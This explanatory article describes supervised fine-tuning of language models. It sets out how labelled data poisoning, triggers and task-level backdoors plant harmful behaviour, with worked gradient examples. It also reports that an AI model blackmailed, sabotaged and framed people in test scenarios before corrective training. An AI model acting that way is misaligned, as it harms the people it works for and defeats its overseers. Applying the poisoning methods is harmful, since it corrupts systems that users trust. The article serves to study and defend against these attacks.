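# Supervised fine-tuning as an alignment method, and how labelled task data can carry harmful intent into a model

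## Supervised fine-tuning and its place in training a language model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers take a model that has already learned from a lot of general text and train it further to reproduce given responses to given prompts. They use SFT to make models both useful and safe. Because the model copies whatever the responses show, it can pick up bad behaviour from bad responses in the training data, whether someone added them deliberately or they got in by accident.

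### From continuing text to answering a request

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, a program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it) to raise the probability of each token that actually came next in web pages, documents and code.

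A model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to behave as an assistant is called a base model. It has learned a lot but answers questions badly. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", because such questions often appear in quiz lists on the web. This is a reasonable guess about the rest of a web page, but it doesn't answer the question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, describes this as a mismatch between the objective of predicting the next token on a web page and that of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

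Prompting closes part of the gap between a base model and a fine-tuned one. The contractors who judged outputs for Ouyang and colleagues preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its base model, GPT-3, 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with a few worked examples. GPT-3 therefore already had some of the ability. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, OpenAI wrote that its training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that the training could do little more, because the whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

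SFT trains a model on labelled examples, each of which pairs a prompt with the response the model should learn to give, called the label. For example, the prompt might be "Summarise this message in one sentence: Tuesday's meeting has moved to Thursday at 3, same room, and Priya will bring the budget figures," and the label might be "The meeting is now on Thursday at 3 in the same room, and Priya is bringing the budget." The training is the same next-token training as before, except that the model now learns to predict the tokens of the response. Task data is a set of labelled examples for one kind of work, such as summarising, coding or medical advice.

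### The usual order of stages

After pretraining and SFT, most developers turn to preference-based training, which uses judgements about which of two or more responses is better. They can train a separate reward model on those judgements and use its scores to train the main model (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF), or train the main model on the judgements directly (direct preference optimisation, DPO). They often add a further round of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces responses, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The checker might run the model's code or compare its answer to a maths problem with the known answer.

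The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two methods by the source of the responses the model learns from. In SFT the responses come from outside the model, ideally from an expert, while in RL the model learns from its own output, which is called on-policy learning.

For one model the public can see every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI, released the data as well as the finished weights. The amounts for the smaller version of their reasoning model, with 7 billion weights, give a sense of proportion:

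| Stage | What the model learns from | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | General text, including web pages and academic PDFs | up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining and long-context training | Selected maths, code, question answering and long documents | 150 billion tokens |
| SFT | Prompts with worked-out reasoning and answers | 2.27 million examples |
| Preference-based training (DPO) | Pairs of responses, one better than the other | 200,000 prompts |
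| RL | The model's own responses, scored | about 100,000 prompts |

For the larger, 32-billion-weight version, everything before SFT took about 47 days of computing, and everything from SFT onwards about 9.

The second row complicates the idea of a base model. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining to prepare the model for SFT. A recent base model has therefore probably been trained on a fair number of assistant-style answers, and will be less likely than GPT-3 to reply to a question with another question.

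The order of the stages varies too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, points out that DeepSeek-R1, an influential Chinese reasoning model, was trained in a loop, with a small SFT stage, then RL, then SFT on the best outputs of the RL-trained model, then RL again. For its successor, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, each with SFT on data from its own field and then RL (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). It merged them by having a single model learn from the specialists' predictions on text that the single model had produced. The Olmo 3 team skipped SFT in a research variant, going straight from the base model to RL, to study how pretraining data affects RL. All the mainstream assistants described here use SFT.

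### From 13,000 examples to nine million

Instruction tuning, which is SFT for general instruction-following, dates from about 2021. Two groups, whose collections were named FLAN and T0, took public datasets from language-processing research, put a written instruction in front of each item (classify this review, answer this question) and fine-tuned models on the combined data. Studies of this kind consistently found that the models also improved at tasks left out of the training.

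InstructGPT made the data for supervised fine-tuning more like what customers were typing. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote responses to prompts that users had submitted to its service and to prompts the contractors had made up. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI used a further 33,000 to train a reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, the kind of task in the examples mattered more than the number of examples. They trained one model on 13,000 demonstrations from their contractors, and others on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0. Judges preferred the FLAN model to the model trained on the contractors' demonstrations about 30% of the time, and the T0 model about 27%. The test prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, which gave the contractor-trained model an advantage. Still, the researchers'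 explanation is convincing: classification and question answering, the staples of academic datasets, made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

SFT datasets have grown a great deal since. The SFT mix in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, had 939,104 prompts. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from Amazon, used 9.01 million examples, roughly 700 times as many as InstructGPT. All came from 17 public datasets, used as released, with no new human annotation. Other language models had written many of the responses. In four years, at least in open recipes, the typical author of a label has changed from a screened contractor following written guidelines to another company's model.

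Developers now want SFT partly to teach a model the basics of being an assistant. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes an Indian-language model, says that fluency alone does not make a helpful assistant, and that SFT teaches the chat protocol: following requests, calling tools, keeping up a conversation, and using the language and script the user asked for. Chang and colleagues expect more of SFT, because in their experience RL works best when the model already formats its answers so that an automatic checker can read them and has some competence in every field that RL will later work on. They call SFT "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". After SFT alone, their model scored 90.8 on the AIME 2025 maths contest, against 84.2 for the finished model released by the maker of the same base model. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, it scored 68.2,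 against 73.9 for the finished model.

This is in tension with OpenAI's older view that fine-tuning only unlocks abilities the model already has. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Chang and colleagues also write that SFT "elicits" much of the model's capability. It is also partly about scale, because three passes over 27 billion response tokens can plausibly teach things that 13,000 demonstrations could not.

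### Teaching a task and teaching conduct

Developers use SFT to teach a model both tasks and conduct. Tasks include solving equations, writing functions and summarising messages. Conduct is how the model behaves whatever the task, including whether it admits ignorance, refuses to help with a crime or secretly acts against its user's wishes.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case of the second. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had found that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime in invented workplace scenarios. The average rate over three tests was 22%. The team then ran SFT on three million tokens of chats in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The rate fell to about 1%, although the chats contained no scenario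 like the tests and the assistant in them only gives advice and takes no actions.

Those chats have the same form as maths examples. Each is a prompt with a response, and the training program raises the probability of the response. Any response contains both knowledge and conduct, and the program trains the model on them together. An answer to a medical question, for example, contains some medicine, but also a degree of confidence, a tone, and a decision about whether to send the person to a doctor. Jiang and colleagues describe SFT as imitation of expert behaviour, with results that depend heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, but the procedure doesn't check whether the demonstrators were experts.

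Developers combine safety data and task data in one training mix. About 90,000 of Olmo 3's 2.27 million SFT examples, or 4%, come from safety datasets, and the rest are mostly maths, code and instruction-following. When Ettinger and colleagues tested datasets separately, adding up to 100,000 safety examples to a small reasoning mix raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, from 19 to 33, while one of the scores on a coding test fell from 35.4 to 31.7. The most likely reason for the gain is that the reasoning mix had little ordinary conversation in it, and safety examples are conversations. Still, the result shows that data collected to teach conduct also changes how well a model does its tasks.

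OpenAI instructed the contractors who wrote InstructGPT's training responses to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. Their demonstrations therefore taught the model compliance as well as the tasks themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse, since users can instruct it to produce something unsafe.

### Two senses of harmful intent

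"Harmful intent" can mean the purpose of whoever wrote or planted the training examples. It can also mean the trained model's tendency to produce harmful responses over some range of prompts. Researchers measure this tendency by counting harmful responses, and calling it "intent" implies nothing about what the model wants or feels.

A tired contractor might write a database query with a security hole by mistake, and a saboteur might write an identical query on purpose. Training on either one changes the model in the same way, because the data doesn't record the author's purpose.

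A model can acquire a harmful disposition from data whose author meant no harm. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that entirely benign fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's existing safety training. It also found a case where the attacker's harmful intent did not carry over to the model. In this attack, the attacker plants a behaviour through examples in one language and expects it to appear in others. Earlier work had reported near-perfect success on larger models, but the attack failed completely on the models tested in the survey, which had 1 to 4 billion weights.

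### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

Data poisoning means adding examples to training data to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. For example, suppose a news company fine-tunes a model to summarise articles, and someone adds examples to the task data in which every summary of a story about a certain airline leaves out the bad news. Other training stages can be poisoned too. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats every stage after pretraining as one that may draw on untrusted sources.

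A trigger is a feature of the prompt that switches on a learned behaviour, such as the airline's name in the example. Early experiments mostly used odd words or strings. Li and colleagues report that researchers have since tried triggers such as long text templates, themes and choice of language. They suggest thinking of a trigger as a kind of condition rather than a particular string.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. The poisoned summariser handles articles about football, elections and every other airline properly, so an editor who tests it on a few dozen ordinary articles will see nothing wrong. In task-level poisoning, the task itself is the condition, with no special name or phrase needed. For example, a model may write insecure code whenever someone asks for code but behave well otherwise. Some damage doesn't depend on a particular trigger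 or task. Li and colleagues use "safety alignment drift" for a general shift away from the model's original safety behaviour, whether towards answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted prompts on which a poisoned model shows the planted behaviour. If the editor gives the summariser 200 critical articles about the airline and 150 of the summaries drop the criticism, the ASR is 75%. This figure should be compared with the rate for a clean model, which also leaves things out. If a clean summariser drops the criticism in 40 of the same 200 articles, the poison accounts for much less than 75%.

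## How one labelled example changes the model

### One training step

In the earlier example, the prompt is a message about a moved meeting and the label is a one-sentence summary. Software splits both into tokens and joins them into one sequence. For each position in the summary, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It computes one set of probabilities for the first token after the prompt, another for the token after "The", another for the token after "The meeting", and so on.

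At each position, the model predicts what comes next from the preceding text of the dataset response, even if it would have written something different. For example, if the response begins "The meeting" but the model would have opened with "Hi team", it is still trained to predict what follows "The meeting". Researchers call this teacher forcing.

The loss measures how badly the model predicted the response, and training adjusts the weights to lower it:

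loss = sum over response tokens of −log p(token | prompt, earlier response tokens)

With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, and a token at 0.001 adds 6.9.

Developers usually leave the prompt tokens out of the sum. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026), which describes a variant of the standard method, does this with a mask that is true only for response tokens. The prompt still affects training because every probability in the sum depends on it. If a prompt contains a trigger, the model learns what to write after the trigger without learning to write the trigger itself.

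To lower the loss, the training program has to know which way to move. The last layer of the model produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If y is the token in the label, the loss at that position is −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j). Differentiating gives the gradient on each logit:

- for the token in the label: p − 1
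- for every other token: p − 0

Suppose that after "The meeting is now on" the model gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.7 and "Tuesday" 0.2, with the last 0.1 spread over everything else. The gradient is −0.3 on "Thursday", +0.2 on "Tuesday" and +0.1 in total on the rest. The program moves against the gradient, so the score of "Thursday" rises and the other scores fall, with most of the reduction on "Tuesday".

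The program can change the logits only by changing the weights. It works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the logits, then adjusts all the weights slightly, usually after averaging these results over a batch of a hundred or more examples.

### Imitation, whatever the example

Roboticists called this kind of learning behaviour cloning long before chatbots. For example, a system can learn to drive by copying the recorded actions of a human driver. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives one form of it as choosing the policy that minimises the sum of log(1/π(action | state)) over the recorded steps. This is the SFT loss if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

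No term in that formula measures whether the response is true, safe or useful. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as reinforcement learning in which every example has a reward of +1 and there are no negative examples, so a poisoned example gets the same reward as any other.

The label also doesn't indicate which other responses are worse. *Logits-Based Finetuning* (2025) gives the example of two sentences about inches that differ only in ending with "1 foot" or "each foot". Both are fine, but training on the first lowers the probability of "each" just as it would for a wrong word. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes training as transferring probability from all other tokens to the one in the label, with no natural stopping point.

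The loss gradient on the logit of each token other than the label equals that token's probability, so training pushes down the most probable of these tokens hardest. In a poisoned example, that is often the safe answer. If the model gives the safe continuation a probability of 0.95 and the harmful label 0.001, the gradients are +0.95 and −0.999, so one step lowers the safe answer's logit almost as much as it raises the harmful one's.

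Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call such cases "confident conflicts", in which the model is sure of its own prediction and the label contradicts it. When they excluded tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and uncertainty from the loss, the model lost almost none of its general ability during fine-tuning. They attribute the usual damage to very large gradients. At the logits, though, the gradient from a confident conflict is at most about 1.4 times as large as the gradient from an equally improbable token on which the model is undecided. Much of the damage therefore probably comes from what the update overwrites. They used ordinary task data, but a harmful label should often create the same kind of conflict in a well-behaved model.

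### One poisoned token among ninety-nine clean ones

Suppose a batch has 100 response tokens, 99 clean and one poisoned. The model gives each clean token a probability of 0.9 and the poisoned token a probability of 0.001. The clean tokens add 99 × 0.105 = 10.4 to the loss, and the poisoned token adds 6.9, about 40% of the total.

The gradient is less lopsided, because its size on any one logit can't exceed 1. If we add up the sizes of the gradients on the correct-token logits, the clean tokens contribute 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 and the poisoned token contributes 0.999. That is about 9% of the total, or nine times the poisoned token's share of the data. Updates follow the gradient, so 9% is the better guide to the token's influence.

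These figures depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Clean tokens alongside one poisoned token at 0.001 | Poisoned share of loss | Poisoned share of gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 at 0.9 | 40% | 9% |
| 99 at 0.99 (clean data already learned) | 87% | 50% |
| 99 at 0.01 (unfamiliar task) | 1.5% | 1% |
| 9,900 at 0.9 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Unfamiliar tasks like the one in the third row do occur. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured the mean probability that models gave to training responses before any SFT. It was about 0.8 for maths and 0.5 for medical reasoning, but only 0.01 for puzzles made of letters drawn in keyboard characters, so a poisoned token in the puzzle data would hardly stand out.

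Real token probabilities also vary much more than those in the example. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, trained models on maths solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. About 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1 before training, and about 75% did after it. The main training signal came from the remaining tokens, typically words that turn the argument, such as "Perhaps" and "Another". A representative set of these had an average loss of 3.5 before training, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.03. A poisoned token therefore competes with many harmless tokens that are also improbable. A harmful response also rarely consists of a single improbable token, and after the first few words of harmful advice, the rest may be quite predictable.

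The example covers only the logits, but training changes the weights. *ProFit* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the smallest possible gradient on the weights also grows as a token's probability falls. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, measured these gradients and found them roughly proportional to 1 − p. Updating a model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than training on those high-probability tokens did. They used reinforcement learning, where each token's gradient has the same form as in SFT, multiplied by a factor. These results don't give the direction of the updates, so adding up the gradient sizes doesn't show whether the gradients from 99 clean tokens reinforce each other or cancel out.

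Researchers disagree about whether a large amount of clean data drowns out a rare token. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that easy tokens are so numerous that fitting them uses up the training before the model learns the rare, important ones. Measurements by Li, Xi and colleagues suggest the opposite, at least for long maths solutions. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that clean data cancels a rare token. In pretraining, the gradient for a rare token's own output weights often comes mainly from the few examples that contain it, because the model gives that token very little probability elsewhere. Clean examples unrelated to the poisoned behaviour may therefore do little to undo it. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs in practice has to be determined by experiment.

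### Why the best fit copies the frequencies

Now suppose the dataset has 100 responses to the same prompt, of which 10 are bad. To keep it simple, treat "good" and "bad" as single tokens, and let q be the probability the model gives to the bad one. The total loss is

−10 log q − 90 log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 10/q = 90/(1 − q), so q = 0.1, where the loss is 32.5. A model that gave bad responses only 1% of the time would have a loss of 47, so training would raise that rate towards 10%. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves more generally that, for each context, the predictor with the lowest loss reproduces the frequencies observed in that context. The update rule gives the same result in the one-token case worked through in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). Each step moves each logit by the learning rate times the gap between the token's frequency in the data and its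 probability under the model, so the logits stop moving when the gap is zero.

If a trigger phrase appears in the prompts for all 10 bad responses and for none of the 90 good ones, the best-fitting model gives a bad response whenever the phrase appears and never otherwise. Its loss is zero, while a model that ignored the phrase could not get below 32.5. Training therefore favours using any feature of the prompt that separates the bad examples from the good ones, whether or not anyone planted it.

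In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) came close to testing the untriggered case. They wrote two versions of biographies for 1,000 invented people that conflicted on one fact, such as the person's university, and trained four small models on both versions with the ordinary next-token loss. In the last few layers, these models became less certain as probability moved onto competing answers, while models trained on only one version of each biography grew steadily more confident. This fits the argument, although uncertainty alone doesn't show that the probabilities matched the frequencies.

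The model's output probabilities match the response frequencies in its training data exactly only if it treats each context separately and trains until the loss stops falling. Most SFT datasets have one response per prompt, so what the model learns depends on which prompts it treats as alike. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studies how training on one example changes predictions on others, and suggests that a fine-tuned model may answer question A with phrases or facts from the response to question B. The output also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable one, a bad response with a probability of 10% never appears, while one at 51% appears every time.

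### Passes, step size and LoRA

An epoch is one pass through the dataset, and the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Both affect how strongly the model learns a given example. In a toy calculation, a model chooses between a safe token and a harmful one, which starts with a probability of 0.001. The model trains only on the harmful token, and each logit moves by the full size of its gradient. Over five passes, the harmful token's probability rises to 0.007, 0.05, 0.26, 0.61 and 0.77. The first pass barely changes the model's behaviour, and most of the change comes in a few passes in the middle. With steps half as large, the probability reaches only 0.12 after five passes.

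Experimenters who want a model to absorb something false rely on repetition. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) repeats each fabricated answer a fixed number of times, on the grounds that a single exposure can't outweigh what the model learned in pretraining. Repetition also reduces the probability a model gives to alternatives. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), models trained repeatedly on the same arithmetic solutions kept 25% to 41% of the probability that the starting model had given to its less likely choices, compared with 91% to 98% for models without the repeated training.

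In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive SFT from an objective that includes such a penalty. They find that the penalty becomes a constant in the ordinary SFT loss, so it has no gradient and does not limit how far the model moves. They therefore recommend a learning rate below the usual 0.00002. In their best case, this raised a chat model's win rate from 15.6% to 21.5%.

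LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training small matrices whose product is added to them. A scaling factor sets the size of that addition. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tests a modified LoRA meant to resist backdoors on a small sentiment classifier, where a very large factor raised the attack success rate to 69.2%. The small matrices also limit how fine-tuning can change the model. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning did, but suffered more from poisoning meant only to make the model worse.

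### SFT as reinforcement learning with a hidden reward

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, showed that the SFT gradient can be written as a reinforcement-learning gradient, in which a reward multiplies the gradient from each sampled response. In this form, the model samples responses to a prompt. The reward is 1/p for a response that exactly matches the label, where p is the probability the model gave that response, and zero for any other. The model samples the matching response with probability p, so p and 1/p cancel in the expected gradient, leaving the SFT gradient.

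Applied token by token, this reading gives a token with probability 0.9 a reward of 1.1, and a token with probability 0.001 a reward of 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that such rewards make training concentrate on rare tokens and explain why SFT often generalises poorly. But the update isn't proportional to the reward, because SFT trains on the labelled token without the model having to sample it. The push on the rare token's logit is 0.999, about ten times the push at 0.9, not 900 times. More usefully, the reading predicts that SFT works at full strength even on a response that the model would almost never produce. Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs could reinforce that response only when the model produced it, about once in a thousand tries.

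As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose multiplying each token's loss by its probability p, which changes the size of the gradient from 1 − p to p(1 − p). In the 99-to-1 example, this would cut the poisoned token's share from 9% to about 0.01%. The new loss also produced models that were better at maths. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9 on five tests before training, 18.0 after ordinary SFT and 31.6 with the new loss.

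The gain depends on the model already knowing the subject. Li, Qiu and colleagues found the same advantage on maths and no real difference on medical reasoning, but the ordinary loss did clearly better on the unfamiliar puzzles. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 2 on 10,000 medical questions. Its average score rose from 31.4 to 33.4 with ordinary SFT and fell to 29.2 with the reweighted loss. A rare token may be a mistake, an attack or a fact the developer wants the model to learn, and the developer can't tell which from its probability alone.

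## What fine-tuning changes in a pretrained model, and how far good examples align it

SFT can turn a base model into an assistant with a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining. One explanation is that SFT changes the model very little and mostly selects among things it could already do. If so, developers need little data to add good behavior, but later training might also need little to remove it.

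### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this idea its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this idea on LLaMa, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, using SFT on exactly 1,000 examples and no preference-based training. The researchers took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short stories. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted the last 50 from an academic collection. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the tone of a helpful assistant. The researchers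 named the resulting model LIMA and kept a version from between the fifth and tenth passes over the data.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's response equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. These percentages include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response 57% of the time. LIMA, fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset.

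LIMA provides limited evidence on safety. Only 13 of its training examples showed the assistant turning down a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when that intent was implicit.

### Task skill keeps growing with more data

Zhou and colleagues relied mostly on people's preferences, which can be a poor measure of skill. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked school maths problems. The first copy got 14.7% of the test problems right and the second got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the answers using the LIMA study's instructions for judges, it preferred the first copy's chatty answers 84.4% of the time and the second's terse ones 0.24%.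 GPT-4o's preferences did match accuracy on questions that need several facts in sequence, where it preferred the model trained on that task.

The same team fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on progressively larger datasets, from 100 examples up to 10,000 where the dataset was big enough. Scores in maths, coding, instruction-following and multi-step questions followed a power law:

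P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The curve didn't level off at a few hundred examples, where the hypothesis would suggest it should, though it has to flatten eventually because no score can pass 100%.

To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full dataset (7,500 examples for maths). So the hypothesis is about right for style but wrong about how many examples a task needs.

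It is less clear whether the extra examples taught new abilities. A model that solves more problems after 7,500 examples may have learned to reason better, or may have become more reliable at reasoning it could already do, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. They also found that the better base models stayed ahead at every amount of data, as Zhou and colleagues would expect. The evidence against their hypothesis is clearer for knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues taught models about 100 news events that happened after their pretraining data ended, and models already fine-tuned on multi-step questions learned and used the new facts better than the base model did.

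### How much of alignment fits in the last step

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure directly how much of alignment is superficial. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, at every token position. At the end, the model multiplies the last list, h, by a matrix W to get the logits:

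logits = W h

Chen and colleagues took Llama 2 base models and froze every layer that computes h. They trained only ΔW, an addition to W, so that the scores became (W + ΔW) h. They trained it to match the probabilities that Llama 2 Chat, the finished chat model, gave on the same text. Since the layers that process the prompt did not change, any improvement had to come from using the information in h differently. They called what the model could gain this way superficial knowledge.

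The results for the model with 7 billion weights were:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | School maths | Harm score on harmful questions | Truthful and informative answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 3.7% | 3.84 | 34% |
| Base model after SFT on the LIMA examples | 5.8% | 4.63 | 42% |
| Base model with only the last matrix changed | 14.0% | 1.00 | 66% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 1.00 | 68% |

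Changing the last matrix made the model as safe as the chat model, but produced only 58% of the chat model's gain in maths, averaged over the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. One problem asked for the total price of three orders of pastries. The modified model set out the steps as neatly as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894. The chat model correctly got $694.

The modified model stopped giving harmful answers but still attempted maths problems, so the base model's activations must already have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Training only had to connect that distinction to a refusal. However, Llama 2 Chat had been through RLHF as well as SFT, so the experiment shows where in the model alignment can be located but not which stage produced it. The added matrix is also not small, with about 131 million numbers for the 7-billion-weight model.

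Fine-tuning on good examples can make a model more harmful, as the second row of the table shows. SFT on the LIMA data raised the base model's harmfulness score from 3.84 to 4.63. Nearly all of the 1,000 examples show an assistant answering the question, and the 13 refusals were evidently too few to teach this smaller model when to refuse.

### Which layers change

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared models layer by layer before and after SFT. They used Mistral 7B and four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights because the developers had released each as both a base model and a version trained with SFT but no preference-based training.

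Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models group the same texts. For each model, they recorded a layer's average activation on each of 1,000 texts and made a table of how similar every text was to every other. CKA measures how well the two tables match:

CKA = tr(K_b K_s) / √(tr(K_b²) × tr(K_s²))

K_b and K_s are the centred tables for the base and fine-tuned models, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A value of 1 means the two models group the texts in the same way, even if SFT has rotated or rescaled all the activations.

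In the 32-billion-weight model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The average activation barely changed in most layers but shifted a great deal in the final five. In a separate fine-tuning run on the 13-billion-weight model, the weights in the last layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

A layer that changes a lot is not necessarily one where training helps much, so this result may not support the superficial view. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models with LoRA on one group of layers at a time. Adding LoRA weights only to the upper-middle fifth of OLMo 2 7B gave a score of 37.5% on school maths, against 28% with LoRA on every layer. In the 1-billion-weight model, using only the top fifth gave 13.5%, against 19% for every layer. Training only the last layers therefore works poorly for maths, which agrees with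 the pastry example.

They concluded that new information overwrites old information in the last layers and combines with it in the middle ones. The evidence for this is weaker, because swapping blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of the 13-billion-weight model changed its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only 0.001 to 0.003. Tuning the middle layers also gave a smaller advantage in the largest model, at 32% against 29%.

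### What a sparse autoencoder adds

A high similarity score can hide important changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared two measures on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers. The first was the cosine similarity between the raw activations before and after SFT, which is 1 if the two activation vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

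The second measure used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features represent something recognisable, such as an apology, a bullet point or computer code. A feature counts as zero unless its strength passes a threshold. Chopra used autoencoders that Google had trained on this model, with up to 262,144 features, and computed the cosine similarity of the lists of feature strengths.

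Chopra fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model for each task. For the three main tasks, with 2,000 examples each, the final figures were:

| What the examples taught | Raw activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.874 |
| School maths | 0.968 | 0.708 | 0.894 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 | 0.898 |

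The two measures are compatible. A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees, so the difference between two activations of equal length is about 28% as long as either one. A shift of that size can push many features across their thresholds. However, some of the drop may come from the autoencoder, which was trained on activations from the model before fine-tuning and may fit the fine-tuned model badly. Chopra kept the autoencoder fixed and treats the whole drop as real change in the model, but keeping it fixed doesn't rule out a bad fit.

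Chopra's further claim that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly affects early layers is doubtful. It rests on safety training having flipped 30 features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method looks for unusually disruptive directions of change in each layer, then lists the ten features that each direction flips most often, so the counts only show that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarity figures in the table suggest the opposite of Chopra's claim, since refusal training changed the features much more at layer 22 than at layer 7. The finding that SFT disturbs code features during tasks that involve no code has a similar weakness, because for the sentence-judging task it rests on four features out of ten.

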